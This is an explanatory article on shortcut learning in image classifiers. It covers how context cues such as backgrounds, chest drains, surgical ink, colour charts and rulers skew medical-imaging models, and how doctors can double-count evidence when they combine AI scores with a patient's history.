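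Context also misleads people, much as an empty meadow can lead a classifier to report sheep. One study in the review compared readings of seven chest X-ray cases with and without a history that hinted at the abnormality. Readers found 84% of the abnormalities with the hint and 38% without it, but all nine false alarms were for findings suggested by the history. In a study of CT scans, five of the requests contained incorrect information, and in three of those cases the report became less accurate after the radiologist saw the request.

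Agarwal and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 227 professional radiologists. They varied whether the radiologists received the clinical history and whether they received predictions from an AI model that used only the X-ray. The history improved the radiologists' diagnoses. The predictions made no difference on average, although the model was more accurate than 78% of the participants.

The study's design may make the history look more useful than it is. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers judged each answer against the combined opinion of five specialists, who had seen the history as well as the X-ray. Participants with the history had the same information as the specialists, which could bring their answers closer to the specialists' even where the specialists were wrong. Agarwal and colleagues report that their results held when they constructed the standard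 in several other ways.

The best argument for letting a model use context is that context often contains information the image lacks, and good diagnosticians use it. A ban on context would hold the model to a standard that nobody applies to doctors, since it would have to ignore evidence such as an enlarged heart.

### Counting the same evidence twice

This defence assumes that the context is new to whoever makes the decision. If a doctor already knows that a patient is 85 and the model has raised its score because the bones look old, the doctor may count the patient's age twice.

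A calculation with invented numbers shows the size of the error. Suppose the odds of a hip fracture in a group of patients are 1 to 10. Old age multiplies the odds by 4, youth divides them by 4, and a faint line in the bone multiplies them by 2. For an old patient with a faint line, the correct odds are

(1/10) × 4 × 2 = 0.8

which is a probability of 44%. The model has used both the line and the age, so it reports 44%. The doctor assumes that the model looked only at the bone and multiplies by 4 again for age. The odds become 3.2 and the probability 76%. For a young patient with the same faint line, the model correctly reports about 5%, and the doctor's second adjustment reduces it to about 1%. Counting age twice makes the doctor too confident about the old patient and too quick to dismiss the young one.

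Badgeley and colleagues simulated this situation with their hip X-rays. To represent the doctor, they used a naive Bayes model, which treats pieces of evidence as independent, to combine the image model's prediction with facts such as age, sex and recent falls. For comparison, they trained a joint model on the image features and the same facts, so it could learn where they overlapped. The simulated doctor had an AUC of 0.84 and the joint model 0.86. When they added information about the hospital's process, such as the scanner and the priority of the order, the AUCs were 0.90 and 0.91.

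These gaps are small, and the simulated doctor still did better with the image model than with the patient facts alone, which gave an AUC of 0.79. Double counting may not explain the whole gap, because a joint model can also learn that a faint line means something different in an old bone. But AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients. If double counting made the probabilities too high for old patients and too low for young ones, much of that error could leave the ranking unchanged.

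Real radiologists seem to make a similar error, although the shared evidence in their case was the image, not the patient's history. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the participants' behaviour best fit a model in which they treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent, when both came partly from the same X-ray. They also gave the prediction too little weight. According to the researchers' analysis, this could only reduce the benefit of AI help, whereas ignoring the overlap could make some decisions worse than they would have been without AI. The predictions improved diagnoses when the AI was highly confident and worsened them when it was uncertain.

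Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, express the problem mathematically. Let v(H) be the value of the human's information, meaning how far it can reduce the expected cost of errors if someone uses it perfectly. Let v(A, H) be the value of the AI's and the human's information together. What the AI adds is then

v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H)

If the AI's output mostly duplicates what the human knows, v(A, H) is close to v(H) and the AI adds almost nothing, even if it is accurate on its own. AI help makes decisions worse whenever the loss from combining the information badly is greater than this added value.

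Amin and colleagues then assume that the human ignores the overlap completely, and work out what happens as the AI improves. With little overlap, even a weak AI helps. With a moderate amount, a weak AI makes the human's decisions worse, and only a sufficiently strong one improves them. With a lot of overlap, the best option is always to let either the human or the AI decide alone. This result is theoretical and doesn't show how much overlap exists in any clinic, but it implies that two models with the same AUC can have different value to a doctor. A model that uses the appearance of the bone adds more than one that infers the patient's age and the urgency of the order, which the doctor who requested the scan already knew.

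The objection is weaker when the radiologist doesn't know the context. Agarwal and colleagues note that scan requests sometimes contain no clinical information, and a radiologist who receives one could learn something from a model that has inferred the patient's age or condition. The objection also doesn't apply in the same way to a system that decides without a doctor, because nobody adds the context a second time. Where a doctor makes the final decision, developers can supply age and similar facts as separate inputs and state that the score already includes them, so the doctor can allow for them. The doctor can't do this for facts that a network has picked up from the pixels without anyone's knowledge.

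## Why paired training data make a model rely on context

Standard training reinforces any cue that lowers the average loss, wherever it appears in the image, so networks learn to detect facts such as a patient's age. Sometimes the context is the better predictor, and a model that did not use it would score worse. But training can also produce a model that relies on context even when the content alone is enough to answer every case correctly.

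### When the context predicts better than the content

Suppose a collection holds 1,000 photographs, and half of them show sheep. Most of the sheep are on hillsides, and most of the photographs without sheep show other places.

| | Hillside | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Sheep | 450 (aligned) | 50 (misaligned) |
| No sheep | 50 (misaligned) | 450 (aligned) |

The model's only content cue is a wool detector that goes off for 80% of the photographs with sheep and 20% of those without. Its error rate is the same on every background. The 1,000 photographs then divide as follows.

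| Background | Wool detected | With sheep | Without sheep | Chance of sheep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillside | yes | 360 | 10 | 97% |
| Hillside | no | 90 | 40 | 69% |
| Elsewhere | yes | 40 | 90 | 31% |
| Elsewhere | no | 10 | 360 | 3% |

A hillside on which the detector finds no wool still has a 69% chance of showing a sheep. Bayes' rule gives the same figure without counting pictures. It starts with the odds before any evidence, which are 1 to 1 because half the photographs show sheep. It then multiplies them by how much more often each piece of evidence occurs with sheep than without. Hillsides are nine times as common with sheep, and a silent wool detector is a quarter as common (20% against 80%), so the odds are

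1 × 9 × 1/4 = 2.25

which is a probability of 2.25/3.25, or 69%.

The background therefore decides the answer whenever the two cues disagree. The most accurate rule is to answer "sheep" for every hillside and "no sheep" for everything else, and the wool detector only changes how confident the model is. This rule reports sheep on empty hillsides and misses sheep in kitchens, as Shane's captioners did, but it is right for 900 of the 1,000 photographs, compared with 800 for the wool detector alone. A developer who compared the two on an in-distribution test would choose the background rule. If sheep then appeared equally often on every background, the background rule's accuracy would drop to 50%, while the wool detector's would stay at 80%.

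The training has worked correctly here. If each cue in the earlier two-cue model instead counts +1 or −1, the average loss on these photographs is lowest when the hillside has a weight of ln 9 (about 2.20) and wool has a weight of ln 4 (about 1.39). A hillside without wool then scores 2.20 − 1.39 = 0.81, which converts to 69% again.

More photographs of the same kind wouldn't help. In a collection of a million with the same proportions, 90,000 of the hillsides without detected wool would have sheep and 40,000 wouldn't, so the chance of a sheep would still be 69%. A larger collection only makes the estimate more precise. Geirhos and colleagues likewise argue that opportunities for shortcuts rarely disappear as real datasets grow.

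Adding 63 empty hillsides and 63 pictures of sheep elsewhere brings each misaligned group to 113. The odds of a sheep on a hillside without detected wool become (450/113) × 1/4, just under 1, so the most accurate rule follows the wool detector when the cues disagree. A more accurate detector has a similar effect. If it is right 95% of the time, the odds with the original photographs are 9 × 1/19, or a 32% chance of sheep. The model would answer "no sheep", but the background would still matter, because the same detector result in a kitchen would mean a chance of only 0.6%.

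Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, describe the medical version of this problem in terms of prevalence. Standard training tends to match a model's average score in each group to the share of that group with the disease in the training data. In the sheep collection, the shares are 90% on hillsides and 10% elsewhere. If the model were then tested on pictures in which half of each group had sheep, its average score would be 83% for the hillsides and 17% for the other pictures. The scores would be too high for hillsides and too low elsewhere.

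### When the content would be enough

If the wool detector is always right, the background adds no information, so Bayes' rule no longer gives a model a reason to use it. Networks often use the background anyway, and one explanation is that it is a simpler feature than the wool.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, defined a cue's complexity as the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the two classes as well as that cue allows. If all the pictures with sheep are brighter than all the pictures without, one piece is enough. If pictures with and without sheep fall in seven alternating bands of brightness, the boundary needs six pieces.

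They then joined two small images, one above the other. One class had a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, and the other had a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. Four standard networks learned to tell the classes apart perfectly. When the researchers shuffled the digits among the test images, the networks did no better than guessing, but shuffling the photographs had almost no effect. The networks had learned nothing useful from the photographs, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

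The digits were also slightly more predictive, so this experiment doesn't show that simplicity can outweigh accuracy, but one by Shah and colleagues does. They gave small networks a one-cut cue that was right 95% of the time and many seven-band cues that were always right. The networks relied only on the one-cut cue and scored about 95% on new data. Networks trained without that cue reached 100% from the same number of examples, so the easy cue reduced accuracy even on an in-distribution test.

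The size of the corrections during training helps to explain this. As in the earlier calculation with wool and green, each correction shrinks as the model's probability gets closer to the label. That probability starts at 0.5 for every picture. A one-cut cue reduces the loss as soon as its weight begins to move, and once it has raised the probability of the right answer to 0.95, the gap has fallen from 0.5 to 0.05. A seven-band cue helps only after several weights have changed together, and by then most examples produce very small corrections. Geirhos and colleagues note that the usual loss function encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor. They compare this to blocking in animals, in which an animal that has learned that a light predicts food sometimes fails to learn a second signal that predicts it equally well.

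One-cut cues that are right 95% of the time get some examples wrong, and those examples produce large corrections during training. The networks in the experiment were 98 to 100% accurate on the training data but about 95% accurate on new data, so they had presumably memorised most of these exceptions instead of learning the banded cues.

Shah and colleagues worked with artificial data and conjecture that their result extends to real images. The conjecture seems plausible for a green hillside, which a network can detect from average colour alone, but nobody has counted how many cuts a network needs to recognise a sheep.

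### Skews in the training set

The simplicity of context can't fully explain why models rely on it. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) studies tasks in which the content always predicts the label correctly and a linear boundary is enough to separate the classes by content, while the context predicts the label correctly only part of the time. Classifiers still relied on the context, which the paper traces to two kinds of imbalance, called geometric and statistical skews.

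The geometric skew concerns how large a classifier's weights have to be. If a linear classifier can separate its training data perfectly and trains for long enough, it approaches the solution with the smallest overall weights that still give every picture a fixed clearance, called the margin, from the boundary. Nagarajan and colleagues found that separating more pictures takes larger weights. They suspect this is because larger collections contain more rare, hard cases.

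Classifying all 1,000 sheep photographs by content would therefore take large content weights. Alternatively, the classifier can put some weight on the background to classify the 900 aligned photographs, and use smaller content weights for the 100 misaligned ones. Both solutions classify every training picture correctly, but the one that uses the background has smaller weights overall.

Let r be the size of the content weights needed for the misaligned pictures alone, divided by the size needed for all of them. With a margin of 1 and a background cue that counts +1 or −1, the weight w on the background satisfies

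1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1

For example, if r is 1/16, the weight is at least 0.5. Moving a sheep from a hillside to a kitchen then lowers its score by at least 1, the entire clearance of the hardest pictures. As r approaches 1, the upper limit forces the weight toward zero. When r is between 1/4 and 1, the lower limit doesn't guarantee a positive weight.

To test this, the researchers trained a linear classifier to separate the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with an added value representing a background colour. As they strengthened the link between colour and label in training, accuracy fell steadily on test images with the link reversed. A modern image network lost at least about 10 percentage points of accuracy in a similar test with coloured lines drawn on photographs.

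The statistical skew arises from the order in which training adjusts the weights. In the sheep collection with a perfect wool detector, both weights start at zero and every picture produces a correction of the same size. All 1,000 pictures push the wool weight upward. The 900 aligned pictures also push the background weight upward, but the 100 misaligned ones push it down, so the net push on the background weight is 0.8 times the push on the wool weight. In general, this factor is 2p − 1, where p is the share of aligned pictures.

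Later corrections are too small to undo this quickly. With the loss function that Nagarajan and colleagues use in their proof, the weight on the background in this example rises to about 1.1 and stays there, because the upward and downward pushes on it then cancel. The weight on wool keeps growing, but only with the logarithm of training time, from about 6.4 after 1,000 units of time to 13.3 after a million. The background's influence relative to wool halves only when the training time is squared.

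By then the model has long been classifying every training picture correctly. But a sheep in a kitchen may be so far from the camera that the wool cue has a tenth of its usual strength. After 1,000 units of time, wool adds 0.64 to the score and the kitchen subtracts 1.1, so the model misses the sheep. After a million units, wool adds 1.33 and the model recognizes it.

Nagarajan and colleagues isolated this effect by copying images. They made two versions of each training image, one with a cue that agreed with the label and one with a cue that disagreed, and trained a network on equal numbers of both. Then they duplicated the images whose cue agreed until these outnumbered the others ten to one, and trained another network. Copies add no new shapes, so the geometry stayed the same, but the second network relied more on the cue for both handwritten digits and small photographs.

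They also proved that, in their simple tasks, linear classifiers don't rely on the context if both skews are absent. They expect real images and deeper networks to produce other failures too. In one experiment, most of the training pictures of cats and dogs were tinted blue and a minority green, with no link between tint and animal. Accuracy still fell by about 20 points or more when every test picture was green. So a large drop in accuracy on new images doesn't prove that a visible context cue was paired with the label during training.

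### How easily a cue can be extracted

Backgrounds usually cover more of a picture than animals do, which gives them a separate advantage as cues. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish how reliably a cue indicates the label (its predictivity) from how easily a model can extract it from the input (its availability). Repeating a cue or making it stronger raises its availability without making it more reliable.

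They measured how much a network relied on each cue and compared this with the reliance of the best possible classifier for the same data. The comparison is necessary because some reliance on context can be correct, as the sheep example shows. They used the term "shortcut bias" only for reliance beyond that of the best classifier.

In one experiment, each image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape gave a clue to the label. When the two clues were equally reliable, a standard network, ResNet-18, relied too much on the larger shape, and the bias grew with the difference in size. When the circle was four times the size of the square, the network was biased toward the circle even if the circle's colour was the less reliable clue.

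The same network also relied too much on real backgrounds. Hermann and colleagues trained it on pictures from Waterbirds in which the bird's appearance identified the label 99% of the time, and varied how well the background predicted the label. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on pictures whose background didn't match the bird fell much further than it would for the best possible classifier. Accuracy recovered somewhat when they made the bird larger, removed patches of the background or took out the background's colour. These results suggest that a background's influence depends on its area and colour as well as how often it matches the label.

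Hermann and colleagues explain the bias with the neural tangent kernel, an approximation that treats a very wide network as a simpler model whose training can be calculated exactly. In this approximation, linear networks have no bias toward available cues. Networks with ReLU units, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero, are more sensitive to whichever cue has the larger product of availability and separation between the classes. By this formula, a cue that is right 85% of the time outweighs one that is right 90% of the time if it is about 1.24 times as available. The proof is a better guide to the direction of the bias than to its size, because the difference between the two cues appears only in the ninth-order term. In their experiments with artificial data, deeper networks were more biased.

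### Whether the content catches up

Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that, under some conditions, a model that learns context first can still learn the content later with longer training or more data.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed a label that depends on whether two inputs differ. Neither input helps on its own, so a network has to learn the combination. A third input matches the label most of the time and works as a shortcut. They proved that the network's response to the shortcut grows exponentially at first. Once the network classifies the examples where the shortcut matches the label by a wide margin, learning slows and the response to the combination remains weak. Accuracy approaches 100% on those examples and 0% on the rest, even when there is enough data for the network to learn the combination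 if the shortcut were absent.

This proof covers only the extreme case in which the share of misaligned examples shrinks toward zero as the number of inputs grows. For a fixed share, such as the 10% in the sheep collection, LaBonte and Muthukumar present preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the combination. The network also keeps the shortcut, in a separate set of units.

*When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) proposes that such a recovery happens because the misaligned examples account for more of each correction once a network has learned the shortcut. In the sheep collection, every picture starts with a gap of 0.5, so the 900 aligned pictures contribute 450 and the 100 misaligned ones contribute 50. If the network then learns to give hillsides a 90% chance of sheep and other places 10%, the aligned pictures contribute 900 × 0.1 = 90 and the misaligned ones 100 × 0.9 = 90.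 The two groups now push the network's use of the background in opposite directions by equal amounts, but both still push it towards using wool.

According to the paper, this can be enough to overcome simplicity bias in capable models. But a network can also reduce the remaining loss by memorising the misaligned pictures, as the one trained on Waterbirds apparently did.

Context can also keep its influence after training has finished. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, treat the training data as clusters, such as sheep on hillsides and sheep elsewhere, and calculate how strongly a linear network responds to each one. If the clusters point in unrelated directions at distance 1 from the origin, the response to a cluster is

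π/(σ² + π)

where π is the cluster's share of the data and σ² is how widely the pictures within clusters vary. Sheep on hillsides make up 0.45 of the collection and sheep elsewhere 0.05. If σ² is 0.5, the responses are 0.47 and 0.09, a ratio of about five to one. If σ² is only 0.01, they are 0.98 and 0.83. Large clusters therefore dominate mainly when the pictures within them vary a lot, as real photographs do. Lim and colleagues also show that the imbalance can persist when the training method controls the margin, so the preference for a wide margin isn't the only cause.

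More data can help if the content is the better predictor. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) compares learning to compressing the labels into as few bits as possible. The total number of bits for a rule is the number needed to describe it plus the number needed to correct its mistakes. The first number is fixed, and the second grows with the amount of data.

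Suppose the background rule takes 10 bits to describe and a perfect content rule takes 1,000 (both numbers are invented). The background rule is right 90% of the time, so correcting its errors takes another 0.47 bits per picture. For 1,000 pictures, it takes about 480 bits in total, fewer than the content rule. For 10,000 pictures, it takes about 4,700, more than the content rule. If the content rule used the wool detector that is right only 80% of the time, its corrections would take 0.72 bits per picture, so it would always need more bits than the background rule.

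More data can even increase reliance on context. If an elaborate context cue, such as the combination of marks that identifies a picture's source, adds information that the content lacks, the benefit of learning it may not outweigh its complexity with a small dataset, but will with a large one. Marty and colleagues report that networks followed the predicted sequence of rules on altered images of handwritten digits. It is unclear whether networks always switch to the better rule, since those in Shah and colleagues' experiment kept the 95% cue despite having enough examples to learn a perfect one.

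The method for updating the weights matters too. Basic stochastic gradient descent (SGD) applies corrections from small batches of examples without rescaling them, while Adam rescales the correction for each weight. On artificial data in *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), models trained with Adam learned more from the complex content cues and less from the simple spurious ones than models trained with SGD. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) uses handwritten digits with one misleading pixel to compare SGD with Muon, a method that makes models learn different cues at a more even pace. SGD did better when the pixel was faint, because the model learned mainly from the digit, but Muon did better when the pixel was bright.

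### Why medical images are exposed

Medical images often resemble the first sheep example, in which the content cue is imperfect. Castillo and colleagues' review found that radiologists usually read images more accurately when they know the patient's history. If experts are uncertain from the visible signs alone, a model can also gain accuracy from any context that predicts the disease.

Even when the signs of disease are sufficient for a diagnosis, they may be hard to extract. The main sign of a collapsed lung is a thin line at the lung's edge with no lung markings beyond it. A fold of skin can produce a similar line, so the model must detect both the line and the absence of markings. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for network input, a line one pixel wide and 100 pixels long covers about 0.2% of the area. A chest drain is thicker and has sharp, high-contrast edges, and writing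 or metal markers on an X-ray also stand out. Differences between scanners can affect every pixel.

*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) found that when texture carries the information in images, networks learned from a few coarse patterns instead of many fine ones, although the fine patterns predicted the label better. If this applies to X-rays, a network could learn overall brightness or layout more easily than a faint line.

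Labels usually don't mark where the sign is either. SIIM-ACR, one of the two datasets Kina and Petersen used, includes outlines of the collapsed area, but they reduced each outline to a single "yes" or "no" for the whole image, as standard classification requires.

Their experiment on the other dataset, CheXpert, shows how strong the effect can be. They chose training images so that 75% of patients with a collapsed lung had a drain and 75% of patients without a collapsed lung had no drain, a weaker link than the 90% in the sheep collection. After standard training, a network had an AUC of 0.995 on cases that fit this pattern and 0.23 on cases that didn't. It usually gave a higher score to a patient with a drain and no collapsed lung than to one with an untreated collapsed lung.

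A drain triples the odds of disease in these data, and its absence divides them by three. A model that weighed the evidence correctly would therefore rank an untreated patient with the disease above a healthy one with a drain only if signs in the lung favoured disease nine times as strongly in the first patient as in the second. Correcting the scores for each group's prevalence raised the AUC on misaligned cases to 0.73, so the network had also learned some of the signs in the lung.

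The exact figures are uncertain because the test set had only 100 images. The drain labels also came from another classifier, and Kina and Petersen kept only the images on which it was most confident. The drains were therefore probably easier to see than those in everyday X-rays, which would make them easier for a model to use as a cue.

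## Chest drains, skin ink and other objects beside the disease

Kina and Petersen chose their X-rays so that drains and collapsed lungs would usually appear together. The same pairing arises in hospital archives without deliberate selection, because doctors take more X-rays after inserting a drain to check whether the lung has re-expanded, and many of those images are labeled "pneumothorax". The drain is probably the closest medical match to Shane's hillside, because it is easy to see and often appears in images with that label.

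### An audit of missed collapsed lungs

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a public copy of CheXNet, a common network design for reading chest X-rays, trained on the 112,120 images in the CXR14 collection. A radiologist reviewed the network's errors and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. The team then labelled the test images by whether they showed a drain, so that they could measure the network's performance on each group.

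In the test set, 80% of collapsed lungs had a drain. The network's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, close to the published figure for the original CheXNet. It was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

Like the waterbirds on land, patients without drains are a minority, so the overall figure reveals little about them. Suppose a model ranked every patient with a drained lung above every healthy patient, but ranked the undrained ones at random. Its AUC would be

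0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90

which is higher than the network's 0.87. Yet the model would be useless for finding collapsed lungs that doctors hadn't already found.

Patients with an untreated collapsed lung most need a detector, because the condition can be fatal untreated but is usually harmless once treated. If a network recognized collapsed lungs by the chest drains used to treat them, and a hospital used it to decide which X-rays a radiologist should read first, treated patients would tend to move ahead of untreated ones. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warn that a regulator could approve a model like this based on its overall score.

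They also tested whether software could have found the problem without a radiologist. They used k-means, a standard clustering method, to group the test images of collapsed lungs by the values the network computes just before its final answer. The method had no information about drains. Drains appeared in 84% of the images in the cluster with few errors and 17% in the cluster with many errors, compared with an average of 80%. A person looking through the cluster with many errors would probably have noticed the missing drains.

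The same method failed on MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal". The network was much better at recognising abnormal images that contained metal hardware, with an AUC of 0.98 compared with 0.91 overall, but hardware was about equally common in the two clusters (29% and 26%). Hardware also differs from a drain because MURA counts an implant as an abnormality, so a model that responds to it is correctly detecting an abnormality. Hardware would be a shortcut if the label were "fracture".

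### Whether the drain explains the difference

The audit compared patients with drains to patients without them, and the two groups differ in more than the drain. Doctors often leave a small collapse to heal by itself, so the collapses without drains may have been harder to see. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found a similar gap in hip X-rays, where another network detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, and no treatment device could explain the difference.

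The three AUCs also seem inconsistent. If the researchers had compared both groups of collapsed lungs with the same healthy patients, the overall AUC would be the weighted average of the other two, about 0.91, but the reported figure is 0.87. They may have used different comparison images for some of the figures. This makes the size of the difference less certain, but probably not its direction, because other researchers found the same pattern on a separate test set.

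In *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020), Graf, Sitek and colleagues at IBM set out to build a pneumothorax detector that would work equally well with and without chest tubes (drains). They combined three models. One classified the X-ray after software had cropped it to the lungs, another used four patches from the top and bottom of each lung, and the third outlined the collapsed area. For comparison, they also tested CheXNet, the related tCheXNet, and a model by Majkowska and colleagues. The table gives the AUCs.

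| Model | All images | With tubes | Without tubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXNet | 0.895 | 0.914 | 0.816 |
| tCheXNet | 0.844 | 0.858 | 0.787 |
| Majkowska and colleagues | 0.940 | not given | 0.890 |
| IBM, cropped lungs | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.941 |
| IBM, four patches | 0.932 | 0.946 | 0.878 |
| IBM, outline | 0.921 | 0.919 | 0.927 |
| IBM, all three combined | 0.958 | 0.960 | 0.948 |

CheXNet again did worse without tubes, by about 10 points instead of 17. Two of the IBM models did as well or slightly better without them, which suggests that the undrained lungs in this test set weren't much harder to read. If so, CheXNet's drop came mostly from the model, not the patients. But only 39 of the 195 collapsed lungs had no tube, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

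It is unclear why the IBM models did better. The outline model learned from images with the collapsed area marked, which separated the disease from the tube. But the cropped-lung model did just as well with mainly yes-or-no labels. Cropping can't be the whole explanation either, because a drain usually runs through the part of the chest that is kept, and the model that looked at patches had a clear gap.

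Graf and colleagues then used the combined detector to look for collapsed lungs that radiologists had missed. They ran it on 20,000 X-ray studies and kept those in which it found a collapsed lung, a separate model found no tube, and the written report didn't mention a collapsed lung. This left 62 studies, and a radiologist confirmed nine of them as missed cases, so most of the alerts were false. Still, a detector that relied on drains would be poorly suited to this task, because patients whose collapsed lung was missed shouldn't have a drain.

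### Drains and the gap between men and women

Several research groups had noticed that chest X-ray models were more accurate for one sex than the other, even when trained on equal numbers of men and women. An earlier study had ruled out one anatomical explanation, the shadow that breasts cast on the image. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) found evidence that chest drains cause much of the gap in detecting collapsed lungs.

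Olesen and colleagues used a slice discovery method, a more elaborate version of the clustering in the 2019 audit. It groups images by the network's internal values and picks out the groups in which the network's probabilities are furthest from the correct answers. The groups it found differed in how many of the patients had drains, so they looked at drains directly. In both collections they studied, CXR14 and CheXpert, the network was more confident that a patient had a collapsed lung if the X-ray showed a drain.

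Among CheXpert patients without a collapsed lung, those with a chest drain also got higher scores for the condition. This is better evidence of a shortcut than the original audit, because the size of the collapse can't explain high scores in patients without one. Still, patients with drains may have other signs of illness or recent treatment that raise the score, and the study didn't remove drains from the images to check.

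Drains were not equally common in men and women. Among CheXpert patients with a collapsed lung, about half of each sex had one. Among those without a collapsed lung, 23.0% of the men and 14.7% of the women did. Imagine a model that looks only for drains and gives every patient with one the same high score. Its AUC is

0.5 + (share of diseased patients with drains − share of healthy patients with drains)/2

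which is about 0.64 for men and 0.68 for women. (Healthy here means only that the lung has not collapsed.) The model would be less accurate for men without using anything about male anatomy. In CXR14, drains were more common among men with collapsed lungs than among women with them (49.5% and 42.8%), which would by itself make such a model better for men. A shortcut can therefore favour different sexes in different collections.

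To test the explanation, Olesen and colleagues measured the network's AUC for men and women in CheXpert twice. The difference between the sexes was statistically significant when the test set had the natural distribution of drains, but not when they chose test images so that drains were equally common in men and women. They conclude that drains account for a large part of the gap. This seems likely, but a difference can exist without being statistically significant, and the two sexes may also have differed in their other illnesses.

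The drain labels are also uncertain. Some came from people without medical training, and images on which they disagreed were left out. Fewer than half of the labelled collapsed lungs in CXR14 had a drain, compared with 80% in the test set of Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, although both sets came from the same collection. Olesen and colleagues point out this discrepancy, but neither study explains it. The true share of cases with drains affects how much an overall AUC hides, but in both studies the model did worse on cases without them.

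Using the slice discovery method, the team also found a possible cue that researchers hadn't suspected. For atelectasis, in which part of a lung loses its air, the groups of X-rays with good and bad results seemed to differ in whether they showed heart monitor wires. The team checked 100 images from each group.

| Patients | Wires, where the network did best | Wires, where it did worst |
|---|---|---|
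| With atelectasis | 99% | 50% |
| Without atelectasis | 10% | 95% |

A network would produce this result if it used the wires as a sign of the disease. However, the researchers are not radiologists, they formed the idea by looking at the same groups, and they did not compare X-rays of the same patient with and without wires. They suggest that wires may also explain the gap between the sexes for atelectasis, but they tested that explanation only for drains.

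### Surgical ink on skin

Researchers can add ink to skin for an experiment more easily than they can remove a drain from a sick patient. Doctors use violet ink to mark suspicious moles, for instance before removing them. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) describes an experiment in which researchers photographed 130 moles and melanomas before and after adding such ink. They made a third set of pictures by cropping the marked ones to remove the ink, then ran all three sets through a melanoma detector that regulators had approved for sale in Europe.

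| Pictures | Sensitivity | Specificity | False alarms among 107 benign moles | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 17 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 100% | 45.8% | 58 | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 100% | 97.2% | 3 | 0.993 |

With ink, the detector caught the one melanoma out of 23 that it had otherwise missed, but it also raised 41 more false alarms (calculated from the specificities). *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* gives much stronger evidence of cause than the drain studies do. It compared each lesion with and without ink, so differences between patients can't explain the change.

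The AUC fell much less than the specificity. If ink added the same amount to every score, the ranking of the lesions and therefore the AUC wouldn't change, but many harmless moles would cross the threshold for "melanoma". In a clinic the AUC could fall further, because doctors mark some moles and not others. A marked harmless mole could then score higher than an unmarked melanoma, which couldn't happen in this experiment because every lesion in the second set had ink.

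The detector also did better on the cropped pictures than on the pictures without ink. This may be either because cropping removed something else around the moles that caused errors, or because the mole filled more of the frame.

The researchers suspect that ink was more common in the melanoma pictures used to train the detector, which would make sense if doctors mainly mark the moles that worry them. They infer this from how the detector behaved, not from a count of its training pictures. An unfamiliar object might also change the output of a model that had never learned to connect it with any disease.

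### A cue that points to "benign"

Some photographs in the ISIC archive, a widely used public collection of skin images, show coloured patches (charts for checking colour) beside the lesion. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, found patches in 46% of the 19,298 benign images they downloaded and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones. A network that classified every image with a patch as benign would be right about all of those images.

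The researchers trained a standard network on these images, then pasted patches into pictures of malignant lesions it hadn't seen. Its sensitivity fell from 88.6% to 19.1%, so it missed most of the cancers, whereas ink had mostly caused false alarms. Filling the same areas with artificial skin changed the scores far less, so the problem was the patch rather than the loss of what it covered.

The patches had also made the ordinary test results look better. The network's specificity was 75.0% on the whole test set, but only 53.7% on the images without patches. Almost half of the test images of benign lesions had a patch, and the network correctly classified 99.9% of these as benign. That fell to 78.8% when Nauta and colleagues used software to replace the patches with skin. The network could therefore recognise most of these lesions as benign without the patch, and the patched images may have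 been easier to begin with.

Nauta and colleagues trained a second network on the same collection after removing the patches, so it could not learn to associate them with benign images. Pasting patches into malignant images still lowered its sensitivity from 83.9% to 51.2%. Some of the first network's failure may therefore have occurred because the pasted patches were unfamiliar, rather than because it had learned to associate patches with benign images. The same caution applies to the ink, because nobody has tested that detector against a version trained without inked pictures.

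### What is known about the rulers

The best-known object in skin photographs is the ruler from the Stanford example that Shane retold in her book. The Stanford network was trained on about 130,000 images and matched dermatologists in a 2017 study. One of its developers, the dermatologist Roberto Novoa, said in Dermatology Times' *The artificial brain as doctor* (2018) that the algorithm was more likely to call a lesion cancer if there was a ruler in the image, because images with rulers in the team's collection were more likely "on average" to be malignant. According to an article in The Daily Beast, this is because dermatologists tend to measure only the lesions that concern them.

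Neither article gives figures for how many of the images had rulers, how much more often those lesions were malignant, or how far a ruler raised the score, and Novoa didn't describe a test in which the team added or removed a ruler. His account is credible because he knew the data and the explanation is simple. But it supports only the claim that the network leaned toward "cancer" when there was a ruler, not the claim in Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels* that the network was "actually" looking for the ruler.

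Even a modest tendency could matter, because the Stanford team hoped to turn the network into a phone app. People who photograph their own moles will rarely include a ruler. If the lack of a ruler lowered the score, the app would be more likely to miss cancers in people whom no dermatologist had examined.

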